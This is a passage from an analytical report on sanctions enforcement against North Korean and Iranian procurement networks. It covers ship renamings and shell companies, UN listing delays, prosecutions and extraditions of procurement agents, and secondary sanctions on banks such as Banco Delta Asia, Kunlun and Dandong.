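| October 1, 2014 | The last of the 13 ships receive their new names |
| January 2015 | The panel asks the committee to add the ships and replacement companies to OMM's entry |
| March 2, 2016 | The Council attaches a list of OMM ships to a resolution |

North Korea thus created all 13 owners within 90 days. The UN took about a year after the seizure to list one company, and another 19 months to publish a list of its ships. Less than three weeks later, the committee decided that four of the listed ships did not belong to OMM's fleet, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1718 (2006) Removes Names* (2016).

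The comparison is imperfect because incorporation dates do not show how long each registration took. OMM also had an unusual advantage, since the same government ran both the registry and the shipping ministry. The UN's formal procedure might have taken only a week, so the UN probably spent most of its year on investigation and diplomacy. But unlike registering a company, which needs only a registrar, listing one requires evidence that fifteen governments will accept, so those steps are hard to avoid.

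All three management companies existed before the listing, which suggests that North Korea was preparing for it. The panel considered the changes an attempt to evade sanctions. But OMM had long controlled ships through companies that each owned or operated one vessel. Several of its ships changed registration together in October 2006, the month of North Korea's first nuclear test.

The ships kept sailing after the listing. Twelve of the 14 stayed in, visited or passed near foreign ports, and port inspectors checked six. The panel knew of no state that had frozen any of the ships. It urged the committee to make clear that a ship counts as an asset, so some governments may have been unsure whether they had to freeze them. Mexico was holding the *Mu Du Bong* over environmental damage and said it would wait for the panel's report before deciding what to do.

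OMM's representatives also stayed in business. Ri Phyong Gu, a North Korean in Bangkok who used the name Steven Lee, handled the *Mu Du Bong*'s affairs from a Thai shipping company both before and after the listing. He told the panel that he had only assisted North Korean ships and knew nothing of the sanctions on OMM. The panel did not believe him. It observed that shell companies can change quickly but that the people who set them up and manage them often remain for years, so it recommended listing more of the individuals as well as the companies.

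### Glocom

Most IRISL and OMM ships changed names after the companies were listed, but Glocom, which sold military radios and other equipment, posed as a Malaysian company from the start. In February 2017, news of a UN panel report revealed that the Pyongyang branch of Pan Systems, a Singapore company, was running Glocom, according to Arab News' *N.Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, UN says*. Defense News' *Sanctioned North Korean arms makers find new cover in Russia's shadow* (2025) reported that Glocom's director, Ryang Su Nyo, was an agent of North Korea's military intelligence service.

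The Pyongyang branch bought components and sold finished radios through bank accounts, front companies and agents, mostly in China and Malaysia. Two of the Malaysian companies were International Golden Services and International Global Systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malaysia's Front Office Role Enabling North Korean WMD Procurement*. Kim Chang-hyok, a North Korean also known as James Kim, was a founding director of International Golden Services. The National found that he was also a director and shareholder of four other Malaysian companies, in technology and trade.

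Louis Low, who managed Pan Systems in Singapore, said that his company had ended its relations with North Korea in 2010 and that the Pyongyang office was using its name. But the UN panel found that Ryang had travelled to Singapore repeatedly between 2010 and 2016 to meet the company's head. These visits cast doubt on Low's claim that relations had ended, though they do not prove that Pan Systems took part in the arms trade.

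Glocom had begun to hide its links to Malaysia before the news broke. In December 2016 it registered a new website that listed no Malaysian contacts, and the next month it advertised a remote-control system for a precision-guided missile. Malaysia, which had tightened its export law since the Khan affair, promised to investigate. Five months after the exposure, the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Glocom Is at It Again* reported that the company still seemed to be selling.

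The panel recommended listing Pan Systems Pyongyang, with Glocom and the two Malaysian companies as aliases, according to the database OpenSanctions. This would have covered all the names investigators knew, but not any company that the same people might register later or that nobody had connected with them.

### Ship numbers, owners and addresses

Governments have looked for identifiers that are harder to change than a name. For ships, they use the IMO number, which is supposed to stay with a vessel for life. The *Iran Yasooj* had the number 9284142 under all three of its names. The *List of relevant ships published under section 31A* (2018), from Hong Kong's Commerce and Economic Development Bureau, gives three names but only one number for the *Ryong Gun Bong*, a former OMM ship. When the United States sanctioned IRISL's fleet in 2008, it published the ships' numbers along with their names.

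Ships' IMO numbers help only if someone checks them. Iran Watch found that they did not always appear on cargo documents such as letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter. *Unmasked* (2021), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that tracks illicit networks, also describes ships that adopt a "fabricated identity" with a registered IMO number obtained by fraud. Shipping companies have IMO numbers too, but a new company receives a new number, so the number does not reveal that the old owners are behind it. A trader who sends guidance units by ordinary freight has no permanent number.

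Shipowners also seem to be reacting faster. Lloyd's List (2025), a shipping publication, used tracking data to find that ships sanctioned in 2024 took an average of 85 days to change flags, while those sanctioned in 2025 took 45. The true difference is probably smaller, because the 2025 average left out ships that would change flags later. Of the 323 ships sanctioned in 2024, 220 had changed flags at least once by the time of the count. Many of these ships probably carry oil rather than weapons, but they face similar checks by banks, insurers and ports.

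Treasury's 50 percent rule, which automatically blocks firms at least half owned by blocked parties, looks at ownership instead. If one blocked trader holds 30 percent of a new company and another holds 20 percent, Americans may not deal with it. Treasury therefore does not have to find and name every subsidiary. (Commerce has suspended its own version of the rule, for the Entity List.)

Applying the rule requires knowing who owns a company, which can be difficult when its shares are in someone else's name. The rule is also based on ownership rather than control, so a company in which blocked parties hold 49 percent is not blocked automatically, even if they still run it. Treasury can list such a company by name, but it must first identify the company and gather evidence.

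The UN's asset freeze is broader in this respect. It covers assets that a listed firm owns or controls, and also those of anyone who works for the firm or helps it evade sanctions. The panel considered the new owners of OMM's ships already covered. But the freeze has little effect unless national authorities apply it, and the ships still visited foreign ports without any state freezing them.

In June 2024 Commerce put Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because many shell companies involved in forbidden shipments had registered there, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025). An exporter who sees such an address on an order has to consider the licence requirement even if the company's name is new. Listing addresses might have worked well against IRISL, since the fourteen shipowners shared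 one Maltese address. OMM's two main replacement managers also gave addresses in the same Pyongyang neighbourhood as OMM.

A company can easily move to another office, however, and the commission noted that Hong Kong lets companies form and dissolve quickly and hide their owners. Listing an address can also affect honest companies in the same building. Even so, it forces a trader to move as well as change its name, and it gives exporters an address to check when they know nothing else about the customer.

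### How often UN sanctions succeed

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied how UN sanctions perform overall, which the cases above do not show. According to the Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*, the project ran from Geneva between 2009 and 2016. Its researchers divided 23 UN sanctions regimes, each aimed at a particular country, into 63 episodes. The Graduate Institute describes these episodes as the full set of UN targeted sanctions imposed between 1991 and 2014.

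The researchers coded each episode using a common codebook (Graduate Institute, 2019), with questions such as whether a permanent Council member was directly involved, whether a regional organization took part, and how much the target depended on trade. They then assessed separately whether the sanctions achieved each of three purposes: changing the target's behaviour, restricting its access to what it needed for the forbidden activity, and sending a signal about a violated norm.

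Biersteker and Bergeijk report in *On target* that sanctions meant to change behaviour were effective in 10 percent of cases, and those meant to restrict or signal in 27 percent. Signalling partly corresponds to deterrence, because a signal can influence other states as well as the target. Biersteker and Bergeijk also count a sanction as successful if it restricts the target or buys time for negotiations. IRISL was restricted in this sense, because it lost its European routes even though it kept trading.

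The percentages are imprecise. Even if all 63 episodes aimed to change behaviour, 10 percent would be about six successes, so reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the rate. The researchers also had to judge how much the sanctions contributed, because targets often faced other pressures too. Many of the regimes dealt with armed conflicts rather than weapons exports, and an episode could involve many targets and several kinds of sanction. Officials therefore cannot use the rates to predict whether listing a particular supplier will stop it, but the rates suggest that they should expect to hinder a target more often than reform it.

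### UN monitoring since 2024

Much of the public evidence on OMM and Glocom comes from the UN panel. Russian and Chinese specialists served on it and signed its 2015 report, which made the findings harder for their governments to dismiss as American accusations. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on March 28, 2024, and the panel closed on April 30, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024). The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so states must still enforce them.

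On October 16, 2024, the United States, Japan and South Korea announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It operates outside the UN, so Russia cannot veto it, but it lacks the panel's formal role of advising the Council's committee. A government that wants to act on its findings through the UN still has to submit a proposal, which Russia or China can block.

The UN sanctions on Iran are in dispute. The Security Council lifted most of them under the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany later invoked a procedure for restoring them, and in September 2025 they returned, along with the list of Iranian firms and individuals. Russia and China reject this as legally invalid, while the United States has cited the renewed resolutions in its own measures against Iran's suppliers. A listed Iranian firm may therefore have its assets frozen in London but not in Moscow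 or Beijing. The United Nations' *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* required the earlier Iran committee to decide by consensus. If a new committee follows the same rule, either Russia or China could stop it from adding the new names that listed firms adopt.

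## What do criminal charges against agents and executives add?

Listing a firm leaves the people who run it free to keep working, as Ri Phyong Gu did in Bangkok for Ocean Maritime Management. A criminal charge targets the individual. If a suspect travels to a country that cooperates with American prosecutors, police there can arrest him and a court can send him to the United States for trial.

A prosecution also puts evidence on the public record, which an INKSNA notice does not, and exporters can learn more from that evidence than from a name on a list. When a Boston court sentenced Sihai Cheng in January 2016, prosecutors said that he had sent Iran 1,185 pressure transducers, gauges that centrifuges need. They also said he knew the gauges were going to the company behind Iran's centrifuge programme. Cheng had used the threat of war between Iran and the United States to increase his profits,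 according to the US Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*.

Prosecutors can also take money that Treasury can only freeze. A bank must hold frozen funds in an interest-bearing account until their owner comes off the sanctions list, but a court can order the funds forfeited. Since 2001, American law has allowed this even when the money is in a foreign bank. If that bank has a correspondent account in the United States, the law treats the customer's deposit as if it were in that account, and officials can seize an equal sum from it. They don't need a conviction and only have to show that the money was more likely than not connected with a crime. *The Long Arm*, a 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, counted only four such seizures. They were rare partly because they can damage relations with the bank's home country.

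Records are harder to get. American investigators can search emails and query American banks, but in the case that ended in ZTE's guilty plea, most of the evidence was outside US jurisdiction. To get it, the Commerce Department gave ZTE only a temporary licence to keep buying American goods, and could let the licence lapse if the company withheld documents.

### From a lead to an extradition

Some cases begin with a tip from industry. In 2012 manufacturers told Homeland Security investigators that Jiang Guanghou Yan, who represented a Shenzhen company, had been asking at a trade show how they detected counterfeit chips. Undercover agents bought doctored chips from him for several years, then arrested him in December 2015 when he came to the United States to complete a deal.

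Investigators must first find an offence under American law. *Export Control Laws* (Fayhee, Dunlap and colleagues, 2013), an issue of a Justice Department bulletin for prosecutors, explains that US export statutes cover goods leaving the United States and the conduct of Americans. Prosecutors can charge a foreign middleman who lies to an American supplier, wires money into the United States under false pretences or causes a shipper to file false papers. The hypothetical trader has probably committed no American crime if it uses neither American parts nor dollars.

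The home state can obstruct the case from this stage on. The Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that a criminal investigation in another country requires that country's authorities to at least tolerate it, and preferably to help. The United States has about 50 treaties under which governments gather evidence for each other, but a request for evidence can alert the suspect. American investigators have therefore been reluctant to share financial information with unfriendly governments.

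Prosecutors then decide whether to seek an indictment, the formal charge. They often hesitate when the suspect is abroad, because they may never get him into court and withdrawing an indictment is harder than obtaining one. If they go ahead, they can ask Interpol, the international police organization, for a Red Notice, the nearest thing to an international arrest warrant. They can limit its circulation so that a hostile government doesn't warn the suspect. Agents may also lure him to a country where police will arrest him. (Prosecutors face none of these difficulties when the suspect lives in the United States, like Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets.)

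The arresting country usually extradites only for conduct that is also a crime under its own law, a requirement called dual criminality. Many American export charges rest on the president's emergency powers, which few other countries have in the same form. Fayhee and colleagues advised prosecutors to also charge the deception as fraud, smuggling, false statements or money laundering, because most legal systems punish those in some form. By 2013, countries including Britain, Germany, Hong Kong and Singapore had extradited suspects in export cases.

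Other countries refused extradition, sometimes under pressure from the suspect's government. Thailand arrested Jamshid Ghassemi, an Iranian air force official, in 2006 for trying to buy accelerometers for missile guidance, and released him two years later. Britain approved the extradition of Nosratollah Tajik, a former Iranian ambassador, but worried that Iran might retaliate against British diplomats. The United States allegedly took four years to respond, and Tajik won his appeal because of the delay. In Hong Kong, officials acting on instructions from Beijing withdrew the authority to extradite a third suspect, Yousef Boushvash, who disappeared after his release.

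Extradition does not guarantee a full trial either. Switzerland sent Gotthard Lerch, an associate of A.Q. Khan, to Germany in 2004. Swiss law did not recognize the German charge of treason, American and British intelligence would not share evidence, and Malaysia and South Africa refused to send witnesses. Four years later a German court convicted him of lesser violations and sentenced him to time already served.

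### Sihai Cheng and Li Fangwei

Cheng was caught because he visited Britain. American prosecutors had charged him in 2013, British police arrested him the following February, and he reached Boston that December, according to Iran Watch's *Indicted Chinese National Lands at Boston's Logan Airport to Face Federal Prosecution* (2014). He pleaded guilty a year later and was sentenced to nine years in prison. In *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, ICE, the immigration and customs agency that investigated him, called it the longest American sentence ever for export violations.

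A week before Cheng was sentenced, the United States dropped the charges against his Iranian co-defendant, Seyed Jamili, as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran. RFE/RL's *Jailed Man Complains U.S. Freed Iranian Co-Defendant In Swap Deal* quoted Cheng's lawyer, who said Jamili had instigated the scheme and called the difference in treatment unfair. The exchange freed seven Iranian prisoners and ended the cases against 14 other people, but according to the Belfer Center, Cheng was still serving his sentence in early 2019.

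Iran held American prisoners whom it could trade for its own citizens, and China later seems to have made a similar bargain in an espionage case. In a warrant published by the US Department of Justice (2024), the president commuted Yanjun Xu's sentence on condition that he leave the United States and not return. Xu had received 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets, and his release coincided with the return of three Americans whom China had detained, according to Tampa Free Press' *President Biden Grants Clemency To Convicted Chinese Spies In Apparent Diplomatic Deal*. Even if a government is unwilling to block a prosecution, it may later cut the sentence short.

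Li Fangwei, the missile-parts dealer also known as Karl Lee, avoided Cheng's mistake by staying in the Chinese port of Dalian. In April 2009 the Manhattan district attorney indicted him on 118 counts for misusing New York banks to supply Iran. In *The talented Mr Lee*, a review of a book about Li, Gibson (2024) traces the case to an associate in South Africa who accidentally sent a payment through Citibank. Li and his associates were still doing business in New York in 2011, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*.

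Federal prosecutors charged Li again in April 2014 and seized $6.8 million through the American correspondent accounts of his Chinese banks. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, and the FBI issued a poster with the only known photograph of him. RFE/RL reported that China's foreign ministry rejected the charges and objected to Washington applying its own law to Chinese companies and individuals. In *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, Liu (2018) used Chinese court records, company registries and trade data to show that Li was still active in China and that his family and associates were exporting to Iran and its neighbours.

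Li may have gone to prison in China in 2019. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) reviewed the evidence in a German documentary and called it circumstantial. Li's older brother told the filmmakers he could not reach him, and a neighbour in Dalian said he was in jail. Someone added an arrest to Li's Chinese Wikipedia page, and the edit disappeared about half an hour later. American officials who had often spoken about Li stopped talking about him. His detention is plausible but unproven. Neither the Chinese nor the American government has confirmed it, and the public evidence does not show what he might have been convicted of.

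Arnold and Salisbury (2023) infer in *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* that the Trump administration and China probably made a secret deal to jail Li. They think the American measures made Li poorer and disrupted some of his business, but that diplomacy put him in prison. If there was a deal, the charges and the reward may have helped indirectly by showing Beijing how much Washington wanted him.

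His business apparently continued without him. In May 2023 the Justice Department unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of Sinotech Dalian. Treasury had blocked the company, a graphite business in Li's network, in 2014. Prosecutors allege that from March 2019 to September 2022 Qiao helped it supply Iran with isostatic graphite, a dense material suitable for rocket nozzles and the nose tips of missile warheads. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Victoria Cheng, 2024) describes two payments, of about $6,255 and $8,840, from a New York account to a front company in China.

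If the Chinese authorities did jail Li, they seem to have left his family's company, Sinotech, open. Li's younger brother owned 76 percent of it. The filmmakers found its factory apparently idle in August 2021, with rusted machinery and overgrown weeds, but a satellite image from October showed a truck beside the raw-materials warehouse. Chinese records from 2023 listed the company as active, with at least eight employees.

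### Dandong Hongxiang

American prosecutors had more success pursuing money in the case of Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a company in a Chinese city on the North Korean border. In 2016 they accused its head, Ma Xiaohong, and other executives of helping Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank that the United States had sanctioned in 2009 for financing weapons procurement. The executives allegedly set up at least 22 shell companies, some in the Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands, to make dollar payments for the bank.

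Ma was in China, beyond the reach of prosecutors, but they could still seize the money. According to the Belfer Center, they took $74 million from 25 accounts, more than ten times what they had taken from Li. The accounts were at Chinese banks, from large national institutions to small regional ones, that all had correspondent accounts in the United States.

By the time the American case became public, Chinese police had opened their own investigation of the company. That was more than Beijing had done about Sihai Cheng or was publicly known to have done about Li. The American evidence may have prompted the investigation, but China may also have had its own reasons to act against a firm that dealt with North Korea.

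The case did not end such business in Dandong. In May 2017 prosecutors obtained an unusual warrant against another company there, Dandong Zhicheng Metallic, which they said was trading coal for sanctioned North Korean entities. The warrant required an American financial institution to watch for the company's payments for 14 days and freeze any that arrived. Such warrants can stop money before it reaches the seller, but prosecutors seldom know when and where a payment will come through.

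### Meng Wanzhou

In December 2018 the United States asked Canada to extradite Meng Wanzhou, a top executive of Huawei, over alleged violations of American sanctions on Iran. The request came during tense US-China trade talks, and Chinese officials accused the United States of using the law as leverage. The Belfer Center thought bad timing and poor coordination were the more likely explanation.

Arnold and Salisbury wrote that Chinese anger at American enforcement had led to "hostage diplomacy", the detention of foreigners as bargaining chips. After Canada arrested Meng on an American extradition request, China detained two Canadians and released them when she went home. The next government that receives such a request will have to weigh the risk to its own citizens, as Britain did when it worried about its diplomats in Tehran.

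Prosecuting Huawei did not require extraditing anyone, because the company could defend itself through its lawyers. Arresting a prominent executive therefore needs a stronger justification than holding her company to account, such as evidence that she personally directed the offence and would otherwise repeat it.

### What the charges achieved

A Belfer Center study concluded that enforcement against procurement agents abroad seemed to have had "little deterrent effect". This is an informed judgment about a set of cases, based on court records, public sources and interviews with current and former officials. The study has no statistical sample and no totals for charges, arrests or convictions. Successful deterrence would also be hard to see in court records, because they include only people who were not deterred.

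Still, some of those people had ample warning. Fuyi Sun tried to buy carbon fibre for China in 2011 from an aerospace company that was an FBI front. He broke off because he suspected the FBI was watching, then came back to the same company in 2015. Agents arrested him the next year, after he had paid them $25,000 in cash and explained how he would mislabel the goods. The study cites criminology research which finds that the certainty of punishment usually deters more than its severity. A dealer who never leaves a protective home state has little reason to fear even a nine-year sentence.

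Charges restrict a suspect's travel and can last a long time. En-Wei Eric Chang, an American and Taiwanese citizen living in Taiwan, was a fugitive for twenty years before receiving a two-year sentence in March 2024 for conspiring to export military goods to Iran (Iran Watch's *Twenty-Year Fugitive Sentenced to Federal Prison for Conspiring to Export Defense Articles* (2024)).

Criminal charges more often remove one member of a procurement network than break it up. Undercover agents caught Nicholas Kaiga, a Belgian who was buying aluminium tubes for an Iranian customer, but they could not act against the customer's front companies in the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. According to Iran Watch, Spain extradited a middleman named Bükey in 2022 in a case involving equipment with uses in weapons research, and an American court sentenced him to 28 months, but his co-defendant remains at large.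 Seizing money probably does more damage than arresting one replaceable buyer. The wider trade has continued despite both arrests and seizures. Iranian customs data showed about 1,300 air shipments of drone and missile components from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*.

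There is less evidence that charges change the home state's behavior. Fayhee and colleagues suggested that American prosecutions had encouraged other countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, to tighten their export controls. But the Belfer Center attributes those two countries' laws to American threats of sanctions. China protested the charges against Li in 2014 and suggested that they would harm future cooperation against proliferation.

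The study mainly warns that the United States can use up its ability to reach suspects and money abroad. Governments that resent American enforcement may share less information and refuse more extraditions, and China and Russia have built payment systems that avoid the dollar. Banks that leave risky countries to escape American penalties also stop reporting on transactions there, so investigators lose information about the places that matter most to them. Arnold and Salisbury (2019), in *Going it Alone*, add that such enforcement can disrupt a network while giving other states less reason to carry out Resolution 1540 themselves.

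The danger is real, but its size is uncertain. Most of the evidence consists of protests and countermeasures, and many governments had neglected the resolution before any American prosecution affected them. The Belfer Center recommends official legal procedures over tools that bypass other governments. Meng's case complicates that advice, because an extradition request to a friendly country is a highly official procedure and it still provoked retaliation. The study's more modest proposal is for Congress to write a separate criminal law on weapons-related trade. American charges would then depend less on presidential emergency powers, and foreign courts could more easily match them to crimes in their own codes.

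## Do secondary sanctions make foreign banks enforce the rules?

Large foreign banks usually enforce American sanctions once they think Washington might cut them off from the dollar. Small banks with no dollar business have less reason to, and forbidden trade tends to move to them. Secondary sanctions appeal to officials because American police cannot arrest a supplier who stays in his own country, as Li Fangwei did in Dalian, but he still needs a bank to collect his money.

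Although the United States cannot forbid a Shanghai bank to handle yuan for a Chinese customer, it can forbid Americans to deal with that bank. The bank must then choose between the customer and its American business, as Kenyon explains in *Secondary Sanctions*. European companies faced the same choice after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and they abandoned their business in Iran even though the European Union still supported the deal. The EU set up a separate payment channel, INSTEX, to keep lawful trade going, but it did not succeed, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025).

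### The bank's calculation

A bank gains by dropping a customer if p × L is greater than G, where p is the probability that keeping the customer leads to a cutoff, L is the profit the bank would lose in a cutoff, and G is the profit it earns from the customer. Suppose the trader in guidance units brings its bank $200,000 a year. The table compares three imaginary banks, counting only one year's profit.

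| Bank | Yearly profit from dollar business | Risk of a cutoff above which it should drop the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | $500 million | 0.04 percent (1 in 2,500) |
| Regional bank | $2 million | 10 percent |
| Local bank | None | No risk is high enough |

The large bank should drop the trader even if it considers a penalty very unlikely. The regional bank might keep the trader for a higher fee. The local bank has nothing to lose directly, but it may rely on larger banks that have something to lose.

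### Banco Delta Asia, 2005

Banco Delta Asia, a bank with eight branches in the Chinese territory of Macau, had served North Korean agencies and front companies for over 20 years. In September 2005 Treasury named it a "primary money laundering concern" under Section 311 of the Patriot Act and proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for it. Treasury's allegations in *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* were mostly about counterfeit money, smuggled tobacco and drugs. Section 311 is a money-laundering law rather than a sanctions law, but it gives other banks the same choice as secondary sanctions do.

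Treasury did not finalize the ban until March 2007, but long before then other banks had cut ties with Banco Delta Asia and its customers had panicked, according to *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea*. The Macau authorities froze 50 North Korean accounts holding $24 million. Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal* called the sum small but the effect devastating, because the bank was North Korea's main link to international finance and foreign banks now refused even its legal business.

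Macau's government also responded, passing a stronger law against money laundering and setting up its first financial intelligence unit within 18 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*.

The pressure did not stop North Korea from testing its first nuclear device in October 2006, but it did give Washington something to bargain with. As part of a nuclear agreement on February 13, 2007, the United States promised to resolve the dispute over the frozen money, as The Washington Times (2007) reported. Returning the money was difficult because other banks were still afraid to accept it after American officials had decided to settle. McGlynn, a critic of the American policy, pointed out that Banco Delta Asia was willing to send the funds on, but any bank that accepted them risked angering Washington.

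### Bank of Kunlun, 2012

The Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese state bank, had much less to fear. On July 31, 2012, Treasury penalized it for serving more than six Iranian banks that the United States had sanctioned over weapons programmes or terrorism. Early that year, Kunlun had moved about $100 million from the accounts of one of them, Bank Tejarat, according to Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq* (2012). American banks had ten days to close any correspondent accounts they held for Kunlun (OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012)).

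There were no such accounts to close because Kunlun had never held one, according to *OFAC iran FAQ 207*. It quotes the Treasury official then in charge of sanctions, who later called Kunlun "a tiny regional bank" with almost no dollar business. Beijing had chosen Kunlun as its main bank for Iranian oil payments, which shielded other Chinese banks from penalties, according to The Algemeiner's *Sources* (2018). One of Kunlun's main products had a name meaning "Iran Connect".

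Kunlun gave way six years later, when it was handling an estimated $1.5 billion a month in Iranian oil payments (The Washington Times, 2018). In October 2018, shortly before the United States reimposed its oil and banking sanctions on Iran, Kunlun told customers that it would stop accepting Iranian payments. The pause lasted two months and left a backlog of about $2 billion. When the bank resumed, it would clear payments only for humanitarian and other permitted goods, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China’s Bank of Kunlun Cuts Iran Sanctions Lifeline*.

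Pedram Soltani, an Iranian business leader, thought Kunlun's majority owner, the Chinese state oil group CNPC, was protecting its interests in the United States. If so, the bank has to consider what its owner could lose. Soltani expected Iranian importers to turn to exchange shops, which could clear smaller payments through Iranian businesspeople in China.

The trade survived, and China now buys about 90 percent of Iran's exported crude oil. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that Kunlun itself and provincial banks with little dollar business often handle the payments.

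### Bank of Dandong, 2017

The next Chinese bank to lose access to the U.S. financial system was the Bank of Dandong, based in the same border city as Dandong Hongxiang, which American prosecutors had pursued the year before. On June 29, 2017, Treasury found that the bank had processed millions of dollars for companies involved in North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. It cut the bank off that November. In Treasury's *FinCEN Further Restricts North Korea’s Access to the U.S. Financial System*, Secretary Steven Mnuchin told banks worldwide to "take note".

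By early September, staff at branches of China's four largest banks in Beijing and the border city of Yanji had already told reporters that they no longer opened accounts for North Koreans, and some branches had begun closing existing ones (The Times of Israel). Reports differed on whether customers could still withdraw their money.

The American action may have frightened these banks, but they may also have been following orders. *Chinese bank ban 'threatens to tighten chokehold' on trade with North Korea* (Wong) cites a report that Beijing told them to suspend the accounts. The law firm Davis Polk (2018) says China's central bank reportedly ordered strict enforcement later in September, after new UN sanctions and a new American executive order. That instruction came too late to explain the first closures, although Beijing could have given an earlier one privately.

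Such closures did not always last, either. Big Chinese banks had also closed North Korean accounts in 2013, after Treasury sanctioned North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, but the effort faded, according to freekorea.us' *Chinese banks are cracking down on N. Korean money laundering again* (2017). Analysts told Wong in 2017 that traders could get around the new curbs with cash and barter.

### The threat over Russia's war industry

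On December 22, 2023, President Biden authorized Treasury to penalize foreign banks for significant transactions linked to Russia's military industry. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, cites reports that banks in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia then delayed or refused Russian payments. Koning (2024) cites customs statistics showing that Russian imports from Turkey fell 33.8 percent and those from Kazakhstan fell 24.5 percent in the first months of 2024 compared with 2023.

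In June 2024 Treasury widened the threat of secondary sanctions to cover dealings with almost anyone it had blocked over Russia. That August, trade between China and Russia fell sharply for three weeks as Chinese banks cancelled or paused payments in large numbers. More than 90 percent of the trade was already in roubles or yuan, but using yuan did not protect banks that had dollar business elsewhere, because Washington could still cut off that business.

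The import figures cover all goods, so they do not show how much military trade stopped. China was still reporting monthly exports to Russia of more than $300 million in the goods most useful for making weapons, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* noted that Russian fuel exports to China, India, Turkey and Brazil kept rising. A Russian factory might wait longer and pay more for Chinese parts, but it could often still get them.

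A specialist quoted in Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* thought the test would be whether Treasury used the new power to penalize any foreign banks. By November 2025, Treasury had not penalized any Chinese bank for handling Russian payments.

The European Union went further in July 2025 and sanctioned two small Chinese banks near the Russian border. One of them, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank, reportedly stopped taking payments from Russia, and other Chinese banks paused their business with it. A small bank may therefore be easier to reach than the table suggests, if it depends on larger banks that fear a cutoff themselves. (China responded by sanctioning two small Lithuanian banks that did no business there.)

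### Lawful customers

Banks also drop customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a Turkish company exports farm machinery to Russia and brings its bank $20,000 a year in profit. If checking its buyers and shipments costs $30,000, the bank is better off closing the account, even if the trade is lawful. The exporter bears most of the cost of the bank's excessive caution.

The wording of the law can make this worse. The 2010 law that Treasury used against Kunlun required it to find that a bank had acted knowingly. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) points out that the 2023 order applies to banks that help Russia's war industry "knowingly or unknowingly". A careful bank can therefore still face a penalty, so some banks will avoid Russia altogether.

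Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) measured a similar effect in trade with Russia after the 2022 invasion, when governments were threatening to add to their sanctions. Trade in goods fell months before sanctions covered them, and trade in a wide range of goods that no government ever sanctioned also fell. They estimate that Russia lost the equivalent of about six weeks of imports over 2022 and 2023. The study covers trade in general rather than bank decisions, and most of the period it examines came before the threat to foreign banks. It still shows that uncertainty about future penalties can stop lawful business.

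This lost trade may be welcome to a government that wants to weaken Russia's economy as a whole, but the harm to other importers counts against the measure if the goal is only to stop weapons parts.

### A company sanction or a state penalty?

Treasury says it punishes a bank for what the bank has done. In 2007 it said that its action against Banco Delta Asia was aimed at the bank, not Macau, and offered to reconsider if responsible new owners took over. The penalties on Kunlun and the Bank of Dandong also fit this description, since neither bank was large enough for its loss of access to threaten China's economy. A bank can usually avoid a penalty by dropping the forbidden customers, whatever its government does.

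The other answer is that a credible threat to a very large bank amounts to penalizing its home state. If Washington cut off one of China's four biggest banks, importers and exporters with no link to Iran or Russia would struggle to make payments, and the Chinese government might have to support the bank. Beijing would face that pressure even though the American notice named only a company.

American law and practice do not fully separate sanctioning companies from penalizing their home states. Treasury can use Section 311 against a whole jurisdiction, and had done so against Burma, Nauru and Ukraine before it named Banco Delta Asia. It withdrew the finding on Ukraine after Ukraine addressed its concerns. On August 24, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that countries themselves would get a deadline to stop doing business with Iran or face sanctions (Mitchell (2026), in *China Faces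 New U.S. Pressure over Iran Sanctions*).

How to classify a cutoff depends on the bank. Cutting off the Bank of Dandong was a company sanction, while cutting off the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China would be a state penalty as well. That would also hurt American companies that trade with China and invite retaliation, so large banks may doubt that Washington would do it. In the earlier calculation, a large bank has a much bigger L but probably a smaller p.

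Bessent's campaign shows this restraint. He said that China was not exempt, but would not confirm that Chinese banks were targets (webindia123's *No one is above the reach of US sanctions* (2026)). The first measures named companies in mainland China and Hong Kong and left out the large Chinese banks. A month before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, Beijing warned that it would retaliate if a major expansion of the sanctions included Chinese companies (China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington’s Iran sanctions* (2026)). Chinese banks must also consider a 2021 law that can punish companies for obeying foreign sanctions.

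### Payment routes outside the dollar

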